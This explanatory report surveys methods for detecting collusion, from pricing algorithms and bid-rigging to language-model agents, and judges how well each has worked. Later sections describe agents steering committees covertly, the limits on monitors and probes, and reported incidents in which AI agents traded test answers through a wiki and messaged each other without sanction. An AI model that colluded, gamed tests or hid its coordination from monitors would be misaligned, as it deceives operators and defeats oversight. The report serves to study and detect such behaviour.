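This result comes entirely from the priors, so it is not evidence of competition. Neither price ever changes, so the record cannot show whether the two prices vary together. A model with a uniform Dirichlet prior over the four price pairs takes longer to learn that only one pair occurs than two separate models take to learn that each seller always prices high. Jamil and colleagues suggest varying the prior to check whether a conclusion is robust. If the auditor lowers the pseudo-count for each pair from 1 to 1/2, the conclusion reverses, and the same 40 rounds favour dependence by 3.6 to 1. The conclusion about perfect turn-taking holds, with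 a factor above 10¹⁰ under both priors.

Yet colluding sellers may earn more by both keeping prices high than by taking turns undercutting each other. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with pricing low as defection and a payoff of 0 for a seller who is undercut, sellers who take turns average 2.5 a round, while sellers who both price high earn 3.

An auditor could instead ask whether prices are higher than competition would produce. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (Hespanhol, 2020) offers a test of this kind. But an agent may also set high prices because it plays badly. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) found that an untrained small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, set prices far above the monopoly price. It ignored its rival and earned only 13% of the competitive profit.

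### Dependence without an agreement

Independent agents often respond to the same information. Suppose two sellers face the same costs, which are high on half of all days. Each independently prices high on 90% of the high-cost days and 10% of the others. A typical record of 40 days might be:

| Days | Both high | Only first high | Only second high | Both low | Bayes factor for dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
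| High cost | 16 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Low cost | 0 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 0.31 |
| All 40 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 800 |

An auditor who doesn't know the costs finds odds of 800 to 1 that the agents' actions are dependent. An auditor who counts high-cost and low-cost days separately, then multiplies the Bayes factors from the two sets of counts, finds odds of about 10 to 1 that the actions are independent.

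An auditor can account for too many shared influences. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) proves that for any pattern of joint yes-or-no outcomes, there is some hidden factor that would make the agents independent once it is known. For the bidders who take turns, that factor is whose turn it is. An auditor who accounted for it would find no remaining dependence and would miss the collusion.

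The auditor therefore has to decide which shared information a competitor could legitimately use. A rise in a shared cost is a good reason for two sellers to raise prices at the same time. Bids that follow a random number unrelated to the item's value are much more suspicious, because competitors have no good reason to use it.

The data used to estimate a shared influence also matter. Jo and colleagues studied which test questions language models got right, and found that accounting for each question's difficulty removed much of the apparent dependence between models. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they used only OpenAI's models, those models seemed unrelated, because the method treated every shared mistake as a sign of a hard question. The dependence reappeared when they added other companies' models. Similarly, an auditor who estimates market conditions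 only from two suspects' prices could mistake collusion for an effect of those conditions. Cost data or prices from unrelated sellers would help distinguish the two.

Shared training can also make agents' actions dependent without collusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, even those from different developers. Agents running the same model are more alike still. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between their forecasting errors, so ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

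Those tasks have right answers, and the dependence in bidding seems much weaker. Xu and colleagues had 20 models bid in simulated auctions, each under three different prompts. After they controlled for everything the agents could see about each order, bids from two deployments of the same model had an average correlation of 0.053, compared with 0.0001 for different models. When they controlled for only two of the six visible features, the correlations rose to 0.110 and 0.023. The same-model correlation fell as the researchers raised the models' temperature setting.

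A single pair of agents would need about 1,400 rounds for a correlation of 0.053 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, but a platform with long records will eventually detect such dependence between innocent copies of one model. Two sellers may also both choose a price of $100, without exchanging a message, because round numbers stand out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea, known as a focal point, to the economist Thomas Schelling.

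In a real market, bidders' actions can be strongly correlated without collusion. Xu and colleagues examined 24 days of automated auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, with 39 bidders. They removed pairs that they could trace to one operator, since running several bidding identities is lawful there. Among the remaining pairs, the most dependent 5% still had correlations above 0.81, or above 0.50 when the researchers also removed pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same times. Some of the remaining pairs may have been colluding, but nobody could tell from the bids. If they were all innocent, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate can't flag correlations below these levels, and a longer record doesn't lower the threshold.

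### Threats that never appear in the record

Two sellers who always price high might be colluding or might have bad pricing rules. Tran and Yu argue that the difference is enforcement. When a cartel member undercuts the others, they respond in a way that makes undercutting unprofitable.

To look for this, the modeller needs to know how each seller reacts to the previous round. As before, it can keep one Dirichlet for each situation, here each possible outcome of that round. *Inferring Markov Chains*, by Strelioff, Crutchfield and Hübler, describes this method for sequences in general.

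Suppose seller B either always prices high, or prices high until seller A undercuts and prices low from then on. After 40 rounds in which both price high, a modeller who started each counter from (1, 1) believes the following.

| Previous round | B if it always prices high | B if it punishes | Times observed | Estimated chance that B prices low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High | 39 | 1/41 |
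| A low, B high | High | Low | 0 | 1/2 |
| A high, B low | High | Low | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both low | High | Low | 0 | 1/2 |

Only the first row has changed. B did not price low in any of the 39 rounds that followed both agents pricing high, so the estimated probability that it will do so is now 1/41. *Predictive Bayesian selection of multistep Markov chains* (2017) uses the same estimate for responses that have not occurred yet. The modeller has never seen B respond to an undercut, so the estimated probability that B prices low after one is still the prior mean of 1/2, with a standard deviation of 0.29, and would be the same after 40,000 rounds without an undercut.

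Comparing the two strategies directly doesn't help either. Both assign probability 1 to every recorded action, so the Bayes factor between them is 1.

With more prices, the record covers even less of the strategy. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) point out that a price record traces only one path through an algorithm's strategy. Two sellers with 15 possible prices can produce 225 outcomes in a round, but if their prices stay constant, the record shows only one of them. If the sellers remember two rounds, there are 50,625 possible histories.

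Sellers sometimes undercut by accident or while experimenting, which gives some evidence of how the other seller responds. If A undercut B in 1% of rounds, 10,000 rounds would include about 100 chances to see B's response. Records of other copies of B might also inform the prior, if someone undercut those copies.

But a seller may cut its price after a rival does because its own most profitable price for this round has fallen, rather than to punish the rival. In the market that Tran and Yu studied, a seller who cares only about this round's profit lowers its price by 29% to 44% of the rival's cut. When they instructed a language model to consider only the current round, its prices still tended to follow its rival's previous price, a pattern that earlier researchers had treated as evidence of punishment.

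### Making one agent deviate

An auditor can get the missing observation by making one seller undercut. Tran and Yu do this in a copy of the market:

1. Copy the market and both agents, including their memories and the random numbers they will use.
2. In one copy, force one agent to change its price for a single round, for example by cutting it 10%.
3. Let both copies continue, and compare the other agent's prices.

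If both sellers were charging 1.81 and one is forced to cut its price to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the altered copy and 1.81 in the unaltered one. Tran and Yu record this as a response of 1.

They trained Qwen3-0.6B against different scripted rivals, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows one run of each kind. The last column gives the total gain over nine rounds from cutting the price by 10%, as a multiple of the competitive profit for one round.

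| Agent trained against | Price when paired with itself | Profit compared with competition | Response to the cut | Gain from cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival that copies its last price | Twice the cost | 1.50 times | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A rival that keeps undercutting | Twice the cost | 1.49 times | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The two pairs would have almost identical price records. In the first pair, each agent had learned not to undercut because its training rival would have copied the cut. Neither agent punishes cuts itself, so either owner could profit by lowering its price. In the second pair, each agent matches the other's cuts, which makes them unprofitable. All three runs against the copying rival produced agents of the first kind, but only four of nine runs against the undercutting rival produced agents of the second kind.

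An auditor can therefore learn more from one forced price cut than from thousands of undisturbed rounds. If B follows its strategy 95% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, a low price from B after the forced cut multiplies the odds that it punishes, rather than always pricing high, by 19. A second test with the same result, started again from high prices, brings the total factor to 361. The auditor should force each agent to deviate in turn, because one may punish while the other doesn't.

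### What a forced deviation can miss

The result depends on which deviation is tested. In the second pair, Tran and Yu found that price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even though the other agent matched them, while cuts of 20% lost money. A seller that punishes only large or repeated cuts could pass a test that uses only one small cut.

A response that looks like punishment may also be unrelated to the rival's cheating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers with Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. The other seller lowered its price in 1,013 pairs after a forced price cut, and in 960 pairs after a forced price increase. In 914 pairs, play returned to the same prices or the same cycle of prices from every possible starting point, so the return to high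 prices after a cut was not evidence of a plan to restore them.

In 92% of these pairs, a one-round price cut lost money, as it would in a cartel. But the researchers also calculated the best possible plan against each partner, and it raised profits by an average of 17.5%. They conclude that deterrence is incomplete and that prices stay high because neither seller tries the profitable deviations. Tran and Yu use a looser standard, counting any rule as enforcement if it responds more strongly than ordinary profit-seeking would and makes the tested deviation unprofitable.

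An auditor can depend less on this choice of definition by testing price increases as well as cuts, then using the responses to search for a better deviation. It can also pair the sellers with new partners. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different training runs and stopped them from learning further, 80% of the price increase above the competitive level disappeared. The sellers' strategies had sustained high prices mainly with the partners they trained with.

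Sellers may still be causing harm even if their records show no punishment. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied a different learning algorithm and found punishments that made one-round deviations unprofitable in only 36% of simulations. When high prices lacked this protection, a seller could typically gain only a few hundredths of a percent by deviating, which it could easily overlook.

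In practice, what an auditor can test depends on its access to the agents. With fixed copies of both agents, it can test what each would do after every possible outcome without disturbing a real market. Eschenbaum and Meylahn use these responses to map how play would move from each outcome to the next. Their measures detect paths that pass through a punishment and return to high prices, so they miss sellers that punish forever. In a small game with three prices, 27 of the 28 equilibria classed as competitive contained a high price protected by permanent punishment. The auditor must also verify that the copies match the agents in the market, and agents that keep learning or use private information may not behave like their copies for long.

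Language models add noise because their answers can differ even when no deviation is forced. When Tran and Yu ran two copies without forcing any deviation, models on their own servers gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of calls, but models they reached through OpenAI's service did so in only 23% to 45%. The auditor therefore needs more repetitions with the noisier models to distinguish a reaction to a deviation from chance.

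If copying is impossible, the auditor could build a replica of the market, but the agents may recognise it as a test and behave differently. The auditor could also arrange a deviation in the real market. This requires control of a seller, costs the seller's owner money and may start a price war. If the rival punishes forever, the auditor gets only one observation before the high prices end. Customers might welcome lower prices, but the test would harm sellers who had a lawful reason for the high ones.

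Even a clear punishing response does not prove that agents have an agreement. The agents in Tran and Yu's second pair learned to match price cuts because this was profitable against a scripted rival. They had never trained together or exchanged messages, yet they enforced high prices when they met.

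## How well have collusion tests worked in markets and games?

Economists looked for cartels in bidding records long before software set prices, and game researchers have looked for card players who secretly help each other. Most of their results come from simulations or from markets where nobody knows for certain who colluded, so it is hard to say how often the tests are right.

### Road repairs in the Midwest

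Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, applied a Bayesian test of collusion to a real market. They studied 495 public contracts for seal coating in Minnesota and the Dakotas from 1994 to 1998, each won by the lowest bidder. Seal coating covers a road with oil and crushed rock to make it last longer. In the 1980s, the owner of the largest firm, here called firm A, went to prison for rigging bids in this market.

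The study first predicted each bid from things that other firms could also see, such as the bidder's distance from the site, its spare capacity and its experience in the state. If firms compete, the unexplained part of one firm's bids should be unrelated to that of another's. Of the 23 pairs of firms that had bid on at least four of the same contracts, four failed this test at the 5% level, and about one would be expected to fail by chance. Only one of those four pairs, firms A and B, had met often. They had both bid on 67 contracts, and the unexplained parts of their bids had a correlation of −0.52, which could happen if they took turns submitting a deliberately high bid. Firms A and C failed a second test because their bids responded differently to the same circumstances.

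The results depended heavily on the choice of cost data. Many more pairs of firms failed the test before Bajari and Ye accounted for firms' knowledge of state regulations, an advantage that contractors told them they had overlooked.

Bajari and Ye then compared three models, in which all firms compete, A and B collude, or A and C collude. Under each model, a bid of b implies a cost:

cost = b − 1 / Σⱼ [gⱼ(b) / (1 − Gⱼ(b))]

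The sum covers the bidder's real rivals and leaves out any cartel partner. Gⱼ(b) is the probability that rival j bids less than b, and gⱼ(b) is the density of its bids at b. Each term measures how readily the bidder would lose the contract to that rival by bidding slightly more. For example, with bids measured as a share of the engineers' cost estimate, a firm that bids 1.00 against three real rivals whose terms are 5 each has an implied cost of 1 − 1/15, or 0.93. If one of the three is its partner, the implied cost is 1 − 1/10, or 0.90, so the same bid implies a larger markup.

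The prior came from two experienced contractors, who thought that half of all markups were below 5% and 99% were below 15%.

| Model | Markup exceeded in 20% of cases | Markup exceeded in 10% of cases | Implied costs below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms compete | 10% | 24% | 3% |
| A and B collude | 16% | 34% | 5% |
| A and C collude | 18% | 58% | 7% |

The competitive model came closest to the contractors' figures, and its posterior probability was almost exactly 1. The calculation favoured it over either cartel model by a factor of about 10¹⁵¹.

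That factor is far too large to take literally. Even the competitive model implies that a tenth of markups were above 24%, which the contractors thought almost impossible. The posterior only divides probability among the three listed models, and all three fit the prior badly. The contractors also ran two of the eleven largest firms in the market, so they may have had a reason to give low figures. Bajari and Ye do not treat the result as proof of competition, and they point out that a cartel would pass their tests of bidding patterns if every firm in the market bid 10% above its competitive bid.

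These tests need cost data and bids on the same contracts, so counting how often each firm bid high or low would not have been enough. Bajari and Ye prove that if the observable cost factors never vary, bids alone cannot distinguish competition from a cartel that leaves out at least one firm.

Porter and Zona had the advantage of studying a known cartel. Bids from firms outside the cartel followed cost measures such as their backlog of work, but the ranking of the cartel's higher bids did not, presumably because the cartel never meant those bids to win. *Missing Bids*, a later paper on procurement auctions, notes that prosecutors still need concrete evidence, but a statistical screen can point regulators to suspicious firms and encourage cartel members to apply for leniency.

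### A test that allows for mistakes

Bajari and Ye's competitive model assumes that firms bid optimally. The test by Hespanhol instead assumes that competing sellers come close to equilibrium but miss it by a random amount each time. The regulator sees both sellers' prices and any outside shock to demand, and then:

1. assumes a formula for demand that contains some unknown numbers;
2. chooses the numbers that bring the observed prices as close to equilibrium as possible;
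3. records the remaining gap for each observation;
4. rejects competition if the gaps do not follow the expected type of distribution.

In the experiments, the expected distribution was exponential, so small gaps are common and large ones rare. Hespanhol simulated one competing and one colluding pair of sellers at each of eight sample sizes, from 10 to 500 observations. The test classified 15 of the 16 pairs correctly, missing only the colluding pair with 10 observations. However, one run at each size is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the simulated competitors made exactly the type of mistakes the test assumes.

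The test also estimates the average gap from the data, so it checks the shape of the distribution but not how large the gaps are. The colluding sellers' average gap was over 60 times that of the competitors, but a cartel with equally large gaps would pass if their distribution had the right shape. Sellers who set prices badly for reasons other than collusion could fail. Separate price counts would not be enough either, because the regulator has to match each pair of prices with the shock that preceded it.

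### Helping a partner at cards

Card games have fixed rules and payoffs, which makes it easier to measure whether one player helps another. Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, did this for three-player poker. At each point in a hand, their program estimates how much each player would win if everyone followed a standard strategy from then on. When a player acts, the program records how much the action changed each player's expected winnings. Adding up these changes gives a "collusion table". Here is part of their example:

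| Whose expected winnings | Change caused by A's actions | Change caused by B's actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 |
| B | +8 | −6 |
| C | −5 | −7 |

One score adds the effects that A and B had on themselves and each other: −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. The other measures favouritism. A helped B by 8 and hurt C by 5, a difference of 13, and B helped A by 13 and hurt C by 7, a difference of 20, for a total of 33. The scores for A with C and for B with C are both negative, so A and B are the suspicious pair.

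Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable records of human play with known colluders, so they created 14 poker programs and had every group of three play a million hands. The colluding programs valued a partner's winnings 90% as much as their own. Other programs favoured whoever sat beside them, to imitate bad players who help someone by accident. Winnings alone would have been a poor way to identify colluders, because the weak colluders lost money overall, though less than other weak players, while strong honest players made a profit.

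Mazrooei and colleagues report that their scores can identify the colluders, but the scores only rank pairs of players for a human to investigate and don't establish with statistical significance that a particular pair colluded. The method doesn't need a description of how colluders behave, so it can catch new schemes. It needs the full history of each hand, which a poker site would have. Counting each player's raises and folds would not be enough, since the same raise can help a partner in one hand and hurt them in the next.

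Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, measure something simpler, the mutual information between two players' actions:

I = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

Here P(x, y) is the share of rounds in which one player chose x and the other chose y. The result is 0 if the actions are independent. It is 1 bit if two bidders choose opposite actions in every round and each bidder uses both actions equally often, since one bidder's action then completely reveals the other's. Bonjour and colleagues report that this measure is a good indicator of collusion, and they extend it to games with hidden information such as poker.

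Mutual information doesn't measure whether anyone benefits. It is 0.19 bits for the earlier bidders who chose opposite actions in 30 of 40 rounds and 0.28 bits for the innocent sellers who shared the same costs, so the innocent pair looks more suspicious. It is 0 for two sellers who always price high. In simultaneous games like these, the auditor can calculate mutual information from counts of joint actions, but not from separate counts for each player.

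### Audits of pricing algorithms

In a widely cited 2020 paper, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than they would under competition, and the researchers suggested that they did so by punishing price cuts. Eschenbaum and Meylahn recently ran the same algorithm 500 times with sellers that valued future profits highly. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, the runs averaged 0.65, and none scored below 0.13.

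In 2024, Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed a statistical audit based on the data that a pricing algorithm collects. They regard a seller as plausibly non-collusive if it had little regret, meaning that its prices were close to the best response to its rivals' prices. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two sellers who always price high earn 3 a round, and either could have earned 5 by undercutting the other. Each therefore has a regret of 2 a round and would fail the audit. The auditor doesn't need to know how the rival would have retaliated, because the comparison takes the rival's actual prices as given.

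The auditor needs to know what other prices would have earned. If a seller has charged only one price, its data may not show how many customers a lower price would have attracted. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) reports that later work by Hartline and colleagues found that an auditor may be unable to tell whether a seller's algorithm has learned to price above the competitive level, even with the algorithm and the seller's data. To calculate regret, the auditor generally has to count how often each pair of prices occurs. Counting each seller's prices separately is enough only in special cases, such as when neither seller ever changes its price.

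Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, apply the idea of a best response to the people who configure the algorithms. Each designer chooses how fast a Q-learning program learns, how often it tries a random price and how much it values future profits. Carissimo and colleagues gave each setting ten options and simulated all one million pairs of configurations. In all but one pair, at least one designer could gain by changing only their own settings. In the remaining pair, both programs choose a random price about 28% of the time and earn profits only slightly above the competitive level. Carissimo and colleagues therefore argue that steady high prices are a sign that the designers coordinated.

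Their proposed test passes two sellers if both price records are noisy, similar to each other and close to the bottom of the price range. An auditor could check this from separate counts of each seller's prices, but would first have to simulate the algorithms that the sellers use, and Carissimo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which ones companies use. The test would also fail a seller who charged exactly the competitive price every day, because that record has no noise, and would pass colluders who coordinate while keeping each seller's price distribution competitive, as in the auctions that Xu and colleagues studied. Carissimo and colleagues only outline the test and give no error rates.

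Eschenbaum and Meylahn need to query a fixed copy of each seller's pricing rule, but they don't need to know demand, costs or past prices. They map how prices would move from every possible starting pair. In a competitive market, many price pairs lead straight back to the usual prices. If the sellers punish price cuts, most routes back pass through the same punishing prices. They therefore find the price pair that the most routes pass through and count those routes.

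Across 1,800 simulated pairs of sellers, this count had a correlation of 0.67 with the profit scale, so it accounts for a little under half of the variation in profits. The correlation was 0.73 among sellers that valued the future most and close to 0 among those that valued it least, which rarely sustained high profits. Eschenbaum and Meylahn don't offer a general cutoff, so there is no false-alarm rate. They recommend the map only as a screen, because a busy point may also reflect an operational constraint or an arbitrary reply to prices that rarely came up in training. Price counts could not replace the map, because they leave out replies to prices that never occurred.

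### High prices without collusion

Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers that can't collude. The sellers don't communicate, each considers only the current round's profit, and neither can carry out a plan to punish the other. Even so, both repeatedly raise their prices almost to the level a cartel would choose.

Each seller's sales equal 1 − (its own price) + 0.7 × (its rival's price), and there are no costs. The equilibrium price is 0.77, and the price that maximises joint profit is 1.67. From past prices, each seller estimates a line:

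rival's price = a + s × own price

If this line is correct, the seller's most profitable price is (1 + 0.7a) / (2 − 1.4s). High prices then arise as follows:

1. Both sellers charge about 0.77, with small random variations that are independent of each other. The true slope, s, is 0.
2. By chance, the variations move in the same direction for a while, and both sellers' estimates of s rise. If a seller's estimate reaches 0.5 and its line still passes through 0.77, its best price seems to be 0.98.
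3. Both sellers raise their prices. The new data show the two prices rising together, which pushes the estimates of s towards 1. With s at 1 and a at 0, the best price seems to be 1.67.
4. Near that price, the increases stop and the random variations no longer move together, so the estimates of s fall. One seller cuts its price, the other undercuts it, and both return to about 0.77.

In these simulations, the sellers gave each new observation a weight of 1%, which is like discounting old rounds by 1%. With smaller weights, the episodes become much rarer. If sellers weight all rounds equally, their average profits eventually settle at the equilibrium level.

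The prices look like those of a cartel that collapses into a price war. A Bayes factor computed from pairs of prices would probably indicate strong dependence. A regret audit would flag the sellers during the high-price episodes, because either could immediately earn more by undercutting the other. Cho and Williams conclude that coordinated price increases are not evidence of collusion without other information, such as how the algorithms work.

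Douglas and colleagues found high prices among even simpler sellers. Their "bandit" algorithms choose between a high and a low price and observe only their own payoffs, with no information that a rival exists. Two identical bandits with no randomness always make the same choice, so their prices are either both high or both low. They each earn more when both prices are high, so they settle on high prices. Bandits that keep trying random prices at a constant rate never settle on high prices in the long run, but if the randomness fades over time, the result depends partly on chance.

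This is a problem for proposals to stop algorithms from using competitors' prices, since these bandits never receive any. It also makes joint action counts harder to use. While the bandits are still trying both prices, their choices match in every round, so an auditor would find overwhelming evidence of dependence between sellers that have never interacted directly. This is a false alarm if the auditor is looking for an agreement to punish, since there is none, but not if the auditor is looking for harm to customers, who still pay the high price.

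### Language-model sellers

Language-model agents can produce the same misleading records. A regret audit would flag the untrained model that Tran and Yu tested, even though it ignored its rival and just priced badly. Because the audit takes the rival's prices as given, it would also treat their two trained pairs alike, although only one pair matched price cuts.

Copies of the same language model may also behave somewhat like identical bandits, since they usually chose the same action in Foster's game. They might therefore learn to keep prices high, but Foster didn't test this.

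Mapping a language model's strategy would take more work than mapping a Q-learning program's. Eschenbaum and Meylahn assume that a seller always gives the same reply to the same past prices, which language models often don't. The auditor could keep a separate Dirichlet for each pair of past prices and query the seller repeatedly about each pair. Using the earlier figures of 225 price pairs and 96 observations per pair, the auditor would need 43,200 queries for two sellers. This total assumes that the sellers' replies depend only on the last round's prices, not on messages or earlier rounds.

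## What have tests and incidents with language-model agents shown?

Language-model agents often exchange messages while they work, so an auditor may be able to compare what they write with what they do. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in teams of agents that were supposed to cooperate.

### Planned and enacted collusion

In one of their tasks, each agent represents a software engineer. The agents discuss a list of jobs, and then each claims one job or none. A formula gives the team credit for finished and urgent jobs, and subtracts points for poor skill matches and duplicate claims. With this formula, the researchers can calculate what any other set of choices would have scored. By their definition, a group of agents colludes if its choices cost the team at least a chosen amount Δ:

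(team's score in normal operation) − (team's score with the group's choices) ≥ Δ

A second measure shows who gains by comparing regret, which the earlier pricing audit also used. The group's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus its own members' average regret. If two colluders could each have earned 2 more and the other agents could each have earned 5 more, the advantage is 3.

Successful colluders have low regret here because they help each other get the best jobs, whereas the colluding sellers in the pricing audit had high regret. An auditor therefore has to know how colluders would benefit before deciding what level of regret is suspicious.

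The main experiment covered 19 language models. Each team did the same tasks with and without a private channel between two agents picked at random. In these two versions, the prompt contained no suggestion of collusion. In a third version, it included an instruction for the two agents to maximise their joint reward. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

| Change from the version with no private channel | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
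|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose message rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

If gains and losses were equally likely, 11 or more of the 19 models would show a gain about a third of the time. Averaged over all models, the private channel alone raised the message rating by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It raised the pair's advantage by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19). The channel therefore made messages more suspicious but did not reliably produce a gain from the agents' actions. Nakamura and colleagues found a significant gain for GPT-4.1 mini in a larger test, but they had picked that model because its first result was high.

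"Collusion on paper" is a term for plans to collude that agents don't carry out. For example, two Kimi K2 agents told to collude made no significant gain, even when they could choose their jobs first. An auditor who read only the messages could accuse agents that had harmed nobody.

Agents can also collude without lowering the team's score. In a hospital simulation, the researchers told some agents to favour themselves without lowering the overall score. When the group included the agent that controlled shared supplies, it usually gained an advantage over the other agents, while the hospital did as well as with an honest team. The collusion would therefore not have been detected by a test based only on Δ.

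These measurements would be hard for an auditor of live agents to repeat because they require a list of suspects, a formula for the value of every alternative, and a run of the same task without the private channel. The channel also gives two agents more opportunity to discuss the task, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of secrecy and extra communication.

### Attempts that leave no public trace

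Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, studied committees of three to eight agents, all copies of the model Qwen3-14B. Each committee discussed two options for four rounds and then voted. The evidence supported one option, but in 1,000 simulated meetings at least one agent had a secret instruction to steer the committee towards the other. Colluders with partners could also talk privately.

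In 57% of these attempts, no colluder argued for the secret target in public before the vote. Most of these quiet attempts failed, but an auditor would still want to know about them.

Mohsin and Rahman tested how much the agents' public positions could reveal. They had another model label each message as supporting one option, the other or neither, then trained a classifier on every member's position in every round. The classifier caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. A three-way Dirichlet for each agent would have contained even less information, because it records only how often the agent took each position. In a second task, where agents reviewed software changes, the classifier caught 36% of attempts.

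Public messages contain some evidence besides the positions. In the committee task, a simple classifier based on word use caught 20% of collusion attempts, and a language model that read the discussion caught 25%. All three methods missed most attempts.

The votes are much more informative, although they come too late to prevent the decision. All the colluders voted for the target in 41% of attempts, while honest agents who coordinated in private all did so in only 2% of meetings. Suppose two agents meet in ten such decisions and both vote for the unsupported option in four of them. If the decisions are independent, the Bayes factor for collusion at these rates is

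(0.41 / 0.02)⁴ × (0.59 / 0.98)⁶ ≈ 8,000

So action counts can provide strong evidence of collusion if the auditor knows which option was right and how often honest agents choose the wrong one. Collusion is harder to detect when honest mistakes are common. Honest reviewers in the software task approved some flawed changes, and a rule based only on approval votes caught 15% of collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate.

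### Monitors that read internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes and produces text. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* describes probes that perfectly separated colluding from honest committees in the type of task used for training. In new types of scenario, the best method caught 38% of collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate.

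The probes did worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one such test, pairs of agents sometimes approved each other's work although they could not check it properly. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance. Reading the messages would hardly have helped either, since the agents stated their collusive reasoning in only 2 of the 229 collusive rounds. Some of the 229 may have been poor judgement rather than deliberate collusion.

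Mohsin and Rahman object that the probes mostly detect the instruction to collude. In the usual training data, every colluder has received this instruction and no honest agent has. The researchers therefore added agents that received the instruction and refused. A probe trained in the usual way scored a colluder above a refuser 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A probe trained with refusers among its honest examples ranked the two correctly almost every time, but only 61% of the time once the researchers removed the instruction from the model's input.

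A probe was also trained on agents that all received the same instruction and chose whether to follow it. It was right 73% of the time without the instruction, so the activations contain some information about the agent's decision. The best version caught 45% of committee attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

A probe that recognises instructions could still be useful if an outsider had inserted an instruction into an agent's input. But the auditor would need white-box access to every agent.

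### When behaviour alone cannot reveal collusion

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for covert collusion between agents from different companies, using only their messages, tool calls and timing. The detector checks whether an agent's output helps predict outcomes such as who wins an auction, and whether that link disappears when the auditor shuffles the agents' identities. It also looks for unusual wording, timing and sequences of tool calls. Records of innocent agents determine the alarm threshold. The paper has placeholder figures instead of measurements, so it is not yet known how well the detector works.

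The theory behind it does give a firm limit on any detector of this type:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε/2)

Here ε is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of records that innocent and colluding agents produce. Any test flags some set of records, so the chance of an alarm can differ between innocent and colluding agents by no more than the total variation distance between those distributions, which is at most √(ε/2). If ε is 0.005, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 6% of colluders.

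ε depends on what the auditor records. For the bidders described earlier, who coordinated through a new shared random number in each round, ε is 0 if the auditor records only one bidder and much larger if the auditor records both. Recording more information can raise the limit, but better analysis of the same record can't overcome it.

More sessions also help. If sessions are independent, their divergences add up, so 100 sessions, each with an ε of 0.005, have a total divergence of 0.5. This raises the limit on the detection rate from 6% to 51%. But to combine sessions, the auditor must know which ones involve the same agents. Ghanem warns that current methods largely miss coordination spread over several sessions, and suggests using stable agent identifiers to link the sessions.

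### The wiki incident

In September 2026, the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that thousands of AI agents had been using a small German-language wiki as a message board. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), the agents, believed to be OpenAI's, traded answers to a timed test. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident misalignment, meaning that the system did not follow human intentions. The incident counts as collusion in the sense used here because the agents coordinated against their operator's intent.

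People could notice that something was wrong without modeling the agents' strategies. The agents wrote openly, and a volunteer moderator began deleting their posts in June. A count of daily edits would also have shown a sudden change, because the wiki had been largely dormant.

An auditor with records only from the test would have seen none of these messages. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers later found similar activity on 12 more websites, some of it from before or after the period in the original report. The wiki record therefore covers only part of what the agents did. In the separate Hugging Face incident, Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although they should have had no contact with one another.

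*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) tested for coordination in the public wiki data. The first test checked whether two edits to the same page within 24 hours came from different agents more often than they would if the agents' names were shuffled at random. The p-value was 0.0005, which looked like strong evidence of coordination.

But the program had already discarded every pair in which one agent made both edits. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents, and shuffling the names could only reduce that number, so the test would have given a positive result for coordination on almost any data. Murtuza noticed the error because the number of pairs by different agents equaled the total.

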